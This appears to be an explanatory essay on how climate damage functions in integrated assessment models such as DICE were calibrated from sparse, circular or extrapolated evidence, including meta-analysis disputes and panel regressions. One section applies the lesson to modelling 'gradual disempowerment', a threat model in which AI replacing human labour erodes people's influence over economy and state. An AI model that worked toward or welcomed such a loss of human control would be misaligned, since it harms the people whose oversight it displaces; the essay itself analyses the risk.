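# Climate damage functions as a precedent for calibrating AI disempowerment models without data

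## What a damage function does, and why the data are missing

A climate damage function is an equation that estimates how much economic output is lost for a given rise in global temperature. Economists use it inside integrated assessment models (IAMs), which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. In these models, output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. The best-known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built it around 1990 and has revised it ever since. He shared the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics largely for this work.

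The results of such a model depend heavily on the curve, yet modellers use it at 3°C to 6°C of warming, which no modern economy has experienced. They have had to choose its shape and steepness without observations at those temperatures. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concluded that we learn "very little" from IAMs and that they are close to useless for analysing policy. People now trying to model how AI might erode human influence over society face a similar choice with even less evidence, and they can look to thirty years of argument over damage functions to see how such a choice can turn out.

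### The loop from output to warming and back

DICE treats the whole world as one economy that produces one good. It moves forward in steps of five years. In the 2023 version, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe equation by equation, each step runs through the same chain:

1. Capital K, labour L and productivity A produce gross output, Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.
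2. Production releases carbon dioxide. Leaving aside land use and other gases, emissions equal σ(1−μ)Y, where σ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output and μ is the fraction that policy prevents.
3. The gas accumulates in the atmosphere and traps heat. Each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the surface by 3°C, partly within a few years and partly over centuries, as the deep ocean catches up.
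4. The damage function converts the temperature into Ω, the share of output lost.
5. What remains is net output, Q = (1−Λ)(1−Ω)Y, where Λ is the cost of cutting emissions. People consume part of Q and invest the rest, and the investment adds to the capital for the next step.

The damage function, at step 4, is the only place where the climate affects the economy. In principle, the damage slows further warming, because a poorer world invests less and later emits less, but this effect is weak. In the baseline run, which extends the policies of 2023 indefinitely, the loss reaches 5.0% of output in 2100 and the temperature keeps rising.

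The damage function has a much larger effect on policy advice. Nordhaus solves DICE by finding the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest welfare over time, and welfare depends on consumption. Warming therefore matters only to the extent that Ω reduces consumption, which here includes money values for health or nature where estimates exist. If a modeller set Ω to zero at every temperature, the best policy in the model would be to make no emission cuts, however hot the world became.

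Governments use IAMs to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value, in dollars, of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Kellett, Weller and colleagues (2018) show how to compute it in *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics*, a tutorial on DICE. They run the model once to get a baseline path of consumption, then again with an extra pulse of emissions, in their example 10 billion tonnes in 2020. The two consumption paths are virtually indistinguishable on a graph. To get the SCC, they discount each year's gap between the paths to its present value, add up the results and divide by the size of the pulse. In their run, industrial emissions stop shortly after 2100, but the losses persist far beyond that date even after discounting.

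Today's social cost of carbon (SCC) includes damage at next century's temperatures, so it depends on the damage function. When Barrage and Nordhaus swapped their damage function for one about three times as steep, the SCC for 2020 rose from $53 to $132 a tonne. The discount rate matters even more, with an SCC of $33 at 5% a year and $429 at 1%. But people can at least argue about a discount rate from market returns or ethics, whereas the damage function is supposed to describe a fact about the world.

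### From one number to a whole curve

DICE's damage function has the form

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is the rise in global mean surface temperature since pre-industrial times, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are parameters. Barrage and Nordhaus set ψ₁ to zero, so that a single number, ψ₂, determines the whole curve.

The function contains some strong assumptions before anyone picks that number. Damage depends only on the current temperature, so the speed and duration of warming have no direct effect, even though seas keep rising for a long time at a constant temperature. The loss is also a share of output, so a world five times as rich loses five times as much at the same temperature.

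With ψ₁ at zero, a modeller can fix ψ₂ with just one assumed pair of values, a temperature and a loss, called an anchor point. DICE-2023 uses a loss of 3.12% of output at 3°C, which gives ψ₂ = 0.0312 / 3² = 0.003467. Choosing a parameter so that the model matches a selected number is called calibration. In statistical estimation, the analyst instead infers the parameter from many observations and gets a margin of error. Calibration to a single anchor gives no margin of error, and the curve passes exactly through the anchor even if the anchor is wrong.

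Away from 3°C, the result depends on the functional form, or the mathematical shape of the curve. The table below compares three curves that pass through the same anchor. The quadratic column is the DICE function, and the linear and cubic columns are simple calculations included for comparison.

| Warming | Linear | Quadratic (DICE) | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
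| 6°C | 6.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Extrapolation means using a curve outside the range of the evidence used to calibrate it. The bottom row shows how much the result can then depend on the choice of curve, since the cubic loss at 6°C is four times the linear one. At 1.5°C, close to present warming, the three curves differ by little more than one percentage point, and growth in world output can vary by more than that from one year to the next. The loss is also measured against a world without warming, which nobody can observe. Even perfect economic accounts for 2026 would therefore do little to distinguish the three curves.

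### How far the record reaches

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, publishes the standard figures for warming so far. Its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. The warmest full year to date is 2024, at 1.55°C ± 0.13°C, according to WMO data reported in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나* (정, 2026).

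November 2026 was hotter still, at 2.05°C in preliminary data reported by the Korea Herald (*World crosses 2C warming threshold in November*, 2026). It was the first month on record above 2°C, and a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) added to the heat. A single month is of little use for a damage function, though, because the T in the equation stands for the climate an economy is exposed to over years. For the underlying trend, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade.

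At that pace the world would reach 3°C around 2085. The UN Environment Programme expects slightly slower warming, reaching 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The DICE baseline is higher, at 3.8°C in 2100 and 5.4°C in 2150, measured from 1765. The model therefore has to estimate losses at two to four times the warming for which economic data exist, which is about 1.5°C.

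Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their damage equation for large temperature increases, explaining that they calibrated it to damage estimates for 1°C to 4°C. They consider this range sufficient because temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. That is slightly overstated for the baseline scenario, which passes 4°C in about 2106 by linear interpolation between their figures for 2100 and 2150. A standard run also continues for 500 years, and discounting reduces the weight of those later centuries but does not eliminate it. More importantly, most of the warming between 1°C and 4°C has not happened yet, so nobody has measured the loss at 3°C. The estimate for it combines other researchers' projections with an allowance for what they left out.

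Economists have records of hot and cold years, and of hot and cold countries. Pindyck accepts that studies of these records have taught us something about crops and mortality. But he objects that they cover small fluctuations over fairly short periods, and that none shows what happens to an economy in the 20 or 50 years after a lasting rise of 5°C.

### Why waiting for data does not help

Modellers cannot usefully wait for data on how an economy fares at 3°C, because those data will exist only once the economy is at 3°C, decades after the emissions that caused the warming. Those emissions cannot easily be taken back. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which commits the planet to a warmer future, according to WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). Even then, the new data would describe 3°C and leave the damage at 6°C as uncertain as before.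 Nor can anyone get the data early by experiment, as Kellett and colleagues note, because there is only one planet.

Governments still make decisions about power stations and vehicles, and each decision implies some value for climate damage. A regulator who leaves climate harm out of a cost-benefit analysis because the curve is too uncertain has in effect used a value of zero, which almost no economist would defend. A US government working group instead ran three IAMs, including DICE, and settled on a central SCC of $21 a tonne, later $33. Pindyck thought this method gave a false impression of precision, but he compared cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe. He saw a case for starting with a rough carbon tax and adjusting it as knowledge improved.

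### The same gap in models of AI and human influence

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis leads to a very similar problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without AI systems suddenly seizing power. It argues that these institutions now serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Losses in one area would then spread to others. For example, companies could use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion in favour of replacing more people, which would make the companies wealthier again. This hypothesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the hypothesis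 includes only feedback that reinforces the decline, and leaves out the organised resistance and social conflict one would expect.

Kulveit and colleagues make their case in words, so anyone who turns it into a working model has to set the strength of each link with a parameter or curve, called a coupling. The damage function is a coupling from temperature to output. A model of disempowerment might couple labour's share of national income to the political influence of ordinary citizens. The reasoning is that a government funded by taxes on workers needs them to be productive and reasonably content, and would need this less if its revenue came from AI profits. In the United States, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. That history provides almost no information about how much influence citizens would lose if the share fell to 30%, let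 alone 5%.

Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income more than on taxing their citizens, are a partial substitute for the missing data. They tend to depend less on their citizens and to answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an illustration. They provide evidence about this coupling much as hot countries do about the damage function, since one thing differs while much else stays the same. An oil-funded autocracy still employs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. Disempowerment models concern states in which AI does those jobs too, and no such state has existed. Waiting for one to appear would repeat the climate problem, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible.

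AI disempowerment is harder to model than climate damage in one respect, because political influence has no agreed unit. A damage function relates warming in degrees to losses in dollars, but an AI modeller must decide what the coupling measures before estimating how strong it is.

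## How DICE's damage numbers were assembled from published estimates

In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018), Nordhaus recalls that no established damage function existed in the early 1990s. He "cobbled together" the first one for DICE from "very rudimentary primary information". Between the 1992 and 2016 versions, he raised the estimated loss at 3°C of warming by about 60%. Among the model's main inputs, only projected economic growth changed more. The new damage function alone raised the model's social cost of carbon for 2015 by 59%.

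Nordhaus made these changes without observing an economy at 3°C of warming. He first listed and priced the losses himself, and later averaged other researchers' totals. He also kept adding allowances for harms that the lists and averages left out.

### A list of sectors, scaled up by four

The early lists used the enumerative method, in which an analyst estimates each kind of harm in natural units (tonnes of grain, hectares of land, deaths), multiplies each estimate by a money value per unit, and adds up the results. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex who built a rival IAM called FUND, has used this method. But in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022), he calls the total a poor approximation of the welfare loss because it ignores price changes and the effects of one sector on another.

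Nordhaus published such a list for the United States in 1991. The items he could price, mainly in farming, energy and coastal land, came to about a quarter of 1% of national income at 3°C of warming. He knew that the list left out a great deal, so he raised the figure to about 1%, an adjustment he called ad hoc. About three-quarters of the new figure therefore stood for harms that nobody had estimated. His 1994 book on DICE kept the 1% for the United States and put the loss for the world at 1.3%. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, describe the 1% as an arbitrary assumption and leave the book's estimate out of their own data.

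*Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025), an actuarial paper that compares three versions of the damage curve, gives the DICE-1992 coefficient as 0.001478, which implies a loss of about 5% of output at 6°C. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016), in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, observed that even 8°C of warming would reduce output by less than a tenth in the early model. The difference between an ice age and a warm period is much smaller than 8°C.

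### The regional lists of 2000

In 2000 Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published a fuller account in their book *Warming the World*. They drew up a list of losses for each of several world regions and combined them into a global loss of 1.5% of income at 2.5°C. Tol's paper breaks this total down by type of harm. Grouping the entries that come from the book gives the following:

| Type of harm | Loss at 2.5°C, % of world income |
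|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.13 |
| Energy and water | 0.05 |
| Coasts (defences, lost land, lost wetlands) | 0.32 |
| Health | 0.10 |
| Settlements | 0.17 |
| Catastrophe | 1.02 |
| Time use (a gain) | −0.29 |
| Total | 1.50 |

A single entry, catastrophe, makes up two-thirds of the total. Howard and Sterner trace it to a 1994 survey by Nordhaus that asked experts how likely 3°C of warming by 2090 was to reduce world output by a quarter or more. Without that entry, the loss is 0.48%. The gain from time use, mostly from more outdoor leisure in mild weather, slightly outweighs the combined losses in agriculture, energy, water and health.

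Listing damages by region let modellers assign larger losses to hot, poor countries than to cool, rich ones. But many of the underlying studies covered only the United States or Europe. Modellers filled in other regions by benefit transfer, which means applying a value from one place to another, usually with some adjustment. Howard and Sterner add that even the most recent enumerative estimates available to them used data from the 1990s.

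### From lists to averages

Nordhaus changed his method for DICE-2013. As Sgouridis and colleagues describe, he fitted a quadratic curve to damage totals for warming of up to 3°C, taken from Tol's 2009 survey of the literature. He then raised the result by a quarter to allow for omitted harms. For DICE-2016, he repeated the procedure with a larger survey he did with Andrew Moffat (2017).

The shape of the curve also changed between versions. The version that the US government working group used to estimate the social cost of carbon had two quadratic curves, one for temperature and one for sea-level rise, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. DICE-2013 went back to temperature alone.

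The next table gives the losses for four versions of DICE in which a single coefficient on T², ψ₂, determines the damage curve. The 1992 and 2008 versions divide output by 1 + ψ₂T², which gives a slightly smaller loss than ψ₂T². The later versions subtract ψ₂T² directly.

| Version | ψ₂ | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.001478 | 1.3% | 5.1% | US sector list, scaled up |
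| 2008 | 0.0028388 | 2.5% | 9.3% | Revised lists |
| 2016 | 0.00227 or 0.00236 | 2.0% or 2.1% | 8.2% or 8.5% | Literature average plus a quarter |
| 2023 | 0.003467 | 3.1% | 12.5% | Literature average plus two additions |

The 2008 coefficient comes from *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith, 2021), which uses it for the standard Nordhaus curve. It matches the 2.5% that Tol lists for Nordhaus's 2008 book. Of the two values in use for 2016, the paper on insurers gives the lower, and *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) gives the higher.

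The estimated loss at 3°C nearly doubled between 1992 and 2008, fell by 2016 and then rose by half. Nordhaus estimated a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points around the 2016 figure of 2.1%, and every other value in that column lies within one standard deviation of it. He explains in his 2018 article that he could not test the curve statistically because the future climate will be so different from the past that damages "have no useful historical observations".

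### The three parts of the 2023 figure

The 3.12% loss at 3°C in DICE-2023 is the sum of three numbers. Barrage and Nordhaus took the largest, 1.62%, from an updated synthesis of published damage studies. The equivalent figure in the previous version was 1.22%. For the update, they relied on a 2021 review by Franziska Piontek and colleagues. The studies in that review overlap closely with those in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

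They then added 1% to this for tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The 1% comes from a 2021 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues, who combined published models of several tipping points, including thawing permafrost and melting ice sheets, in one IAM. It is therefore also a model result, and it depends on the assumptions of each model used.

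Barrage and Nordhaus chose the remaining 0.5% themselves, as a judgemental adjustment for impacts that nobody has reliably quantified, uncertainty in general, and recent research that their synthesis does not include. The last reason is a little odd, since one could add published research to the synthesis. There are no data to show whether 0.5% is a better choice than 0.2% or 2%.

Dividing the loss at 3°C, 0.0312, by 3² gives ψ₂ = 0.003467, so the loss at 6°C is 0.003467 × 36 = 12.5%. Doubling the warming multiplies each of the three parts of the loss by four.

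| Part of the loss | At 3°C | At 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of published studies | 1.62% | 6.5% |
| Tipping points | 1.00% | 4.0% |
| Judgemental adjustment | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| Total | 3.12% | 12.5% |

The 6°C column uses no evidence beyond what went into the 3°C column. Barrage and Nordhaus chose to add 0.5% of world output at 3°C to cover gaps, and the quadratic form raised this to 2% at 6°C. The tipping-point loss also quadruples, though there is no particular reason for damage from ice sheets or permafrost to grow with the square of temperature. Crossing a threshold could just as easily cause a jump in damage followed by little further change.

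Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the 2016 one, but the published coefficients give a ratio of about 1.5. Nearly half of the 3.12% comes from the two additions, so the treatment of gaps in the literature affects the estimate almost as much as the published findings do.

Their warning against using the curve outside 1°C to 4°C has precedents. An article on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, quotes an earlier statement by Nordhaus that damage estimates are "virtually non-existent for temperature increases above 3°C". Such warnings have had little effect on practice. Bjordal and colleagues say that the Nordhaus curve is strictly not valid beyond 3°C but is often extrapolated further, and they plot it to 6°C. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE-2023. Warming in that model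 reaches 4.2°C by 2100, just past the 4°C limit, if AI speeds up growth like a new industrial revolution and climate policy stays weak.

### How a meta-analysis can go wrong

Since 2013, DICE's damage numbers have been based on meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies. Each study supplies one or more pairs of temperature and loss, and the analyst fits a curve to them by regression. In medicine, where meta-analysis is common, each trial recruits its own patients, so chance errors in different trials tend to cancel out. Damage estimates are seldom that independent. If two modellers rely on the same crop study, its errors affect both estimates, and pooling the estimates doesn't remove them. Estimates may therefore agree closely only because they draw on the same sources.

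The pool of studies was also very small. Howard and Sterner point out that five of the 13 studies in Nordhaus's 2013 regression were his own. Another four came from the two other main modellers in the field. Tol's more recent table has 69 estimates from 39 studies, but Nordhaus wrote or co-wrote nine of those studies.

Some of these estimates repeat earlier ones. The 1994 book, with its assumed US loss of 1%, was the basis for a 1996 paper by Nordhaus and Zili Yang, but Tol counts the two as separate studies. He also lists a loss of 2.0% at 2.9°C from a book Nordhaus published in 2013. Howard and Sterner exclude that book because Nordhaus got his figure by combining the estimates in Tol's 2009 survey. An average of old estimates was therefore included in a later average as a new estimate. Pindyck cited this kind of circularity in his case against IAMs.

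Howard and Sterner tested how much the copying mattered. They counted an estimate as a duplicate if its author had since updated it by the same method, or if it relied on another estimate already in the data. Removing duplicates cut their data from 43 estimates to 26 and raised the average loss from 6.3% to 9.5% of GDP. The 17 duplicates averaged about 1.4%. One extreme value, a 99% loss at 12°C, inflates both averages, but without it the average still rises, from roughly 4.1% to 5.9%. Part of the rise occurs because the remaining estimates are for slightly more warming, 3.1°C on average instead of 2.8°C.

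Simple mistakes can also matter when there are so few estimates. Tol's 2009 survey in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* contained only 14. In 2014 he published a correction because two of them had lost their minus signs, which made losses look like gains. The statistician Andrew Gelman drew attention to errors in the temperatures, and the journal's editors published a further correction in 2015. The IPCC also issued several corrections and later retracted some of them. Nordhaus fitted a curve to the original survey for DICE-2013, so any such errors he didn't catch would have carried over into the model.

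The early surveys suggested that moderate warming would make the world better off. Tol's 2022 update has more than twice as many estimates as his previous one, and its central estimate is a loss at every temperature. Tol's own 2002 study is one that still reports a gain, of 2.3% of income at 1°C.

### Three meta-analyses, three curves

Nordhaus and Moffat, Howard and Sterner, and Tol drew on much the same literature, but their damage estimates for 3°C of warming differ by a factor of more than four.

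| Meta-analysis | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Tol | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Nordhaus and Moffat, as used in DICE-2016 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Howard and Sterner, as applied by Bjordal and colleagues | 8.3% | 26.5% |

The figures for Tol combine his fitted curves using his own weights. They are not quite comparable with the others, because Nordhaus adds a quarter to damages for omitted harms, as do Howard and Sterner when they draw their damage function, and Tol does not.

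Howard and Sterner get a steeper curve partly by removing duplicate estimates and partly by adjusting for what each estimate covers. A study that counts only market losses will usually find less damage than one that also counts harm to health and nature. Their regression therefore estimates separate effects for studies that omit non-market harm, include catastrophes or allow for effects on productivity, which lets them predict the loss that a study with fuller coverage would report. When they put their preferred curve into DICE-2013, the social cost of carbon rose three- to fourfold, or four- to fivefold with catastrophic damage included.

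They also accept some unusual evidence. The 99% loss at 12°C comes from Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, who based it on how much of the inhabited world would become too hot for people. Another estimate comes from a 2014 exercise in which Nordhaus assumed that the international 2°C limit was the best policy and calculated how large damages would have to be to justify it. It seems a stretch to count the result as an estimate of the damage, since it is the amount that supporters of the limit must implicitly believe in.

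Tol says that Howard and Sterner misread some papers, counted some estimates twice and included six papers with no new estimate, though some 200 others would qualify on the same grounds. He also objects that they mix effects on the level of output with effects on its growth rate. Combining the two requires assumptions about how growth losses build up. Howard and Sterner list an 11.5% loss at 3°C for a 1995 paper by Aubrey Meyer and Tony Cooper, but Tol notes that the paper does not contain that number. Howard and Sterner say they adjusted the paper's result because the paper valued lives in all countries at rich-country rates. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an estimate still counts as evidence after someone else has reworked it.

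Tol's table counts some of Nordhaus's work more than once, and giving each study equal weight does not fix that. Howard and Sterner's data include numbers that are hard to defend as measurements. Removing both faults would probably bring the curves closer together, but how close would again depend on what someone chose to leave out.

*Between Two Worlds* (2022), a working paper on the gap between Nordhaus's damage curve and Howard and Sterner's, reports that Nordhaus used both in his Nobel paper to show how uncertain the damages are. The US Environmental Protection Agency used Howard and Sterner's curve in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon. In workshop slides, Howard (2026) reports that the disparities remain after newer work by Tol and by Barrage and Nordhaus. He is still asking why a technique with a reputation for objectivity produces such different estimates.

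The pooled estimates are even less informative about the shape of the curve. Tol fitted eight shapes and weighted them by how well they matched his data. The pure quadratic that DICE uses received 14% of the weight and a straight line received 12%. The straight line gives a loss of 2.4% at 3°C and 4.7% at 6°C, while the quadratic gives 1.5% and 6.1%. The data barely distinguish between them, so the choice of a quadratic rests mostly on convention and the belief that damage should accelerate. Economists who think it accelerates much faster have proposed steeper curves for high warming.

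Tol's uncertainty range is also wide. On the side of larger losses, the standard deviation grows by 1.43 percentage points per degree of warming, so at 3°C it is 4.3 points, more than twice his central estimate.

### What a sum of known losses leaves out

Unlike a single coefficient on T², a list of losses by sector shows which known harms are large and where researchers disagree. Tol compared eight studies that report their results by sector. At 2.5°C, the largest average loss, 0.63% of income, comes mainly from the effect of heat on workers' productivity. Health follows at 0.38% and agriculture at 0.26%. The health estimates range from 0.01% to 0.90%, so anyone who doubts a study's total has good reason to check its health estimate.

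Each study leaves out sectors that others include. When Tol filled every gap with the average of the studies that did cover the sector, the mean total rose by 63%, from 1.58% to 2.56%. The Nordhaus and Boyer total nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.9%. Some of these averages rest on very few estimates. Only two of the eight studies have their own figure for the largest item, and one figure is more than three times the other. More importantly, this method can fill a gap only if somebody has estimated the missing harm. The studies behind DICE-2023 generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, as Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge, and averaging more such studies would not account for these harms.

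The sum is a lower bound on the true loss only if the listed items are accurate and the missing ones are harmful on balance. Most of the known omissions do look harmful, but the estimates for the listed items are uncertain. In *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues (2023) built damage functions from physical models of separate impacts. Their medium estimate was a loss of 10% to 12% of GDP at 3°C, excluding biodiversity, health and tipping points. That is at least six times the literature average in DICE-2023, which appeared a month earlier.

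Adding up damage estimates for different sectors also assumes that losses in one sector don't affect losses in another. Sgouridis and colleagues give the example of farmland in Bangladesh. A model may count land lost to the sea as coastal damage, while its agriculture estimate responds only to temperature and so treats the flooded land as still farmable. Computable general equilibrium models, which simulate many linked markets, can capture some of these connections. But Tol notes that they follow the national accounts, and so omit direct harm to health and nature.

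A single total also doesn't show who bears the losses. In some estimates, savings on winter heating roughly cancel the cost of land lost to the sea, but the people who save on heating are rarely the ones who lose land. The value placed on a human life often depends on income, and in some studies a life in a rich country counts for up to 15 times as much as one in a poor country.

Valuing losses at current prices is perhaps the most serious problem when the losses are large. Agriculture makes up only about 4% of world output, so a list that values crops at today's prices would put the loss of half the world's harvest at about 2% of output, less than the DICE-2023 figure for 3°C. The actual harm would be far greater, because food would become scarce and its price would soar. Current prices give reasonable estimates for small changes in the harvest, but the estimates get worse as losses grow,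 and modellers need them most at high warming.

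## Estimates from observed temperatures and economic output

Economists can measure how temperature affects total output instead of pricing harms one sector at a time. They regress output, as recorded in national accounts, on year-to-year variation in temperature. The resulting estimate includes every effect that shows up in GDP, even those nobody thought to list. It also has a margin of error, unlike a curve drawn through a single anchor point. But published estimates of the loss range from about 1% of world output per degree of warming to more than 20%.

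### Comparing a country with itself

Hot countries are poorer on average than cool ones, but they also differ in history, institutions and disease, so a simple comparison between them can't isolate the effect of heat. Panel data, which follow many countries over many years, allow economists to compare each country with itself in warmer and cooler years. The usual method has three steps:

1. For each country, subtract its average temperature and its average growth rate over the whole period. This removes the influence of anything fixed, such as location.
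2. For each year, subtract the average across all countries. This removes shocks that affect every country alike, such as a world recession.
3. Regress the remaining variation in growth on the remaining variation in temperature. The slope is the estimated effect of one degree.

In practice, a single equation does all three:

g_it = α_i + λ_t + βT_it + ε_it

Here g_it is growth in country i in year t, T_it is its temperature, α_i and λ_t are the country and year averages, and β is the effect of one additional degree on growth. The residual, ε_it, is the part of growth the equation does not explain.

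Suppose country A normally grows by 4% a year and country B by 3%. One year A is 1°C warmer than usual while B has normal weather, and both grow by 2%. A is then two percentage points below its usual growth and B is one point below. Heat cannot explain B's shortfall, so economists treat one point as a shock common to both countries and attribute A's other point to the heat. Over thousands of such comparisons, coincidences should largely cancel out. Economists call this a quasi-experiment because hot years occur more or less at random and are not caused by recessions.

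Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken published an influential early study of this kind in 2012, using data for 1950 to 2003. They found that a year 1°C hotter than usual reduced growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, with no clear effect in rich ones. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used data on 166 countries for 1960 to 2010 and added a squared temperature term, which let the effect of an extra degree depend on how warm a country already was. Their curve peaked at an average annual temperature of about 13°C, so warming would help cold countries and harm hot ones. They projected that unmitigated warming would reduce world GDP per person by 23% in 2100. Barker, a critic of the paper, says this is about nine times Nordhaus's estimate.

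### From a hot year to a hotter climate

A panel regression measures the effect of weather, but a damage function requires the effect of climate. A farmer may lose part of a harvest in one hot summer, while one who expects every summer to be hot may change crops, dig a well or sell the land, and could lose less. Lasting heat could also do more damage, because some responses to a single bad year, such as drawing down groundwater or savings, do not work indefinitely. Warming also affects many places at once, whereas a region that has a drought alone can buy grain from its neighbours at close to the normal price.

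*A Guide to Climate Damages*, a working paper that reviews these estimates, argues that researchers face a trilemma because a method can do at most two of three things: identify effects from quasi-random variation, avoid relying on a particular economic model, and measure the effects of warming that is lasting, widespread and expected. Panel regressions do the first two. To estimate the effects of lasting warming from their results, an analyst has to assume how people would adapt and how markets would respond, and the weather record does not test those assumptions.

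### Level effects and growth effects

The results depend most on how long a loss is assumed to last. With a level effect, output is lower while the temperature is higher, but the economy keeps growing at its normal rate. With a growth effect, the growth rate stays lower, so the loss accumulates.

Suppose the world warms by 1°C and stays there, and output in the first year is 1% lower than it would have been without the warming. The table shows the losses in both cases over 80 years, measured against the same baseline.

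| Years after the warming | Loss with a level effect | Loss with a growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 33.1% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 55.2% |

The growth column comes from multiplying output by 0.99 each year, and 0.99^80 is about 0.448. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it would be 4.9 times its present size after 80 years. A level effect reduces this to 4.8 times and a growth effect to 2.2 times. People would be richer than today in both cases, but the final loss is 55 times larger under the growth effect, even though the first-year observation is the same.

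Economists can try to distinguish a level effect from a growth effect by looking at what happens after a hot year. If the heat had a level effect, output returns to its old path once temperatures return to normal, so growth is one point lower in the hot year and one point higher in the next, and the two changes sum to zero. If it had a growth effect, output does not return to its old path and the sum stays at minus one. Researchers therefore include the temperatures of earlier years, called lags, in the regression and add up the coefficients.

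The errors add up as well. Suppose a study estimates the effect in the hot year and in each of the next ten years, with a standard error of 0.3 points for each estimate. If the errors are independent, the sum of the estimates has a standard error of 0.3 × √11, or about one point, which is as large as the effect in the example.

Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, tested how much the choice of equation matters. Economic theory does not prescribe a particular one, so they estimated 800 plausible models, which differed in features such as the shape of the temperature effect, the number of lags, and whether temperature affected growth or the level of output. They then compared how well each model predicted data left out of the fitting. Many models did about equally well, including some with no temperature effect.

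Those models nonetheless gave very different projections for 2100. Among the best-performing growth models, the 95% interval for the effect of warming ran from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%. The level models mostly gave losses of around 1% to 3%, close to those in the main IAMs. Newell and colleagues also found evidence of level effects in models with lags. They found statistically significant effects of temperature on GDP in poor countries and on agriculture, but not on GDP in rich countries or on growth rates. As Barker notes, they showed that growth regressions are sensitive to time trends, which let a country's growth drift for reasons unrelated to climate.

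A gain of 359% is absurd as a forecast. It arises because small errors in an annual growth rate compound for the rest of the century, and the historical data are too noisy to rule out such errors.

Policy models are sensitive to the same choice. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of an integrated assessment model (IAM) from published components. For each version, they calculated how much worse each policy did than the best one. The largest shortfalls came from cutting emissions slowly in versions where warming had lasting effects on growth, as in the curve by Burke and his co-authors.

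A few unusual country-years can also strongly influence the estimates. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, re-ran several well-known studies with parts of the data removed. According to Curtin, dropping six of more than 6,000 observations from the 2015 study weakened its estimated effect by about a quarter. The influential observations were economic booms and disasters that happened to occur in unusually hot or cold years. Rwanda's genocide took place in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Neither event had much to do with temperature, but when a regression fits one curve to all countries, both events affect its prediction of how warming will change the United States economy.

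### The rise and retraction of a Nature paper

Dividing countries into regions is one way to get more information from a short record. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) did this in *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Nature published in April 2024. They used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions, according to PIK's announcement, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year*. Besides average temperature, they included daily temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. They took a middle position on persistence, allowing a change in climate to affect growth for up to ten years but not permanently.

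"The Economic Commitment of Climate Change" estimated that average income in 2049 would be 19% lower than without further climate change. It called this loss "committed" because past emissions had already made it unavoidable, and its projections for high and low emissions only became distinguishable around 2049. The loss came to $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The paper projected a 62% loss by 2100.

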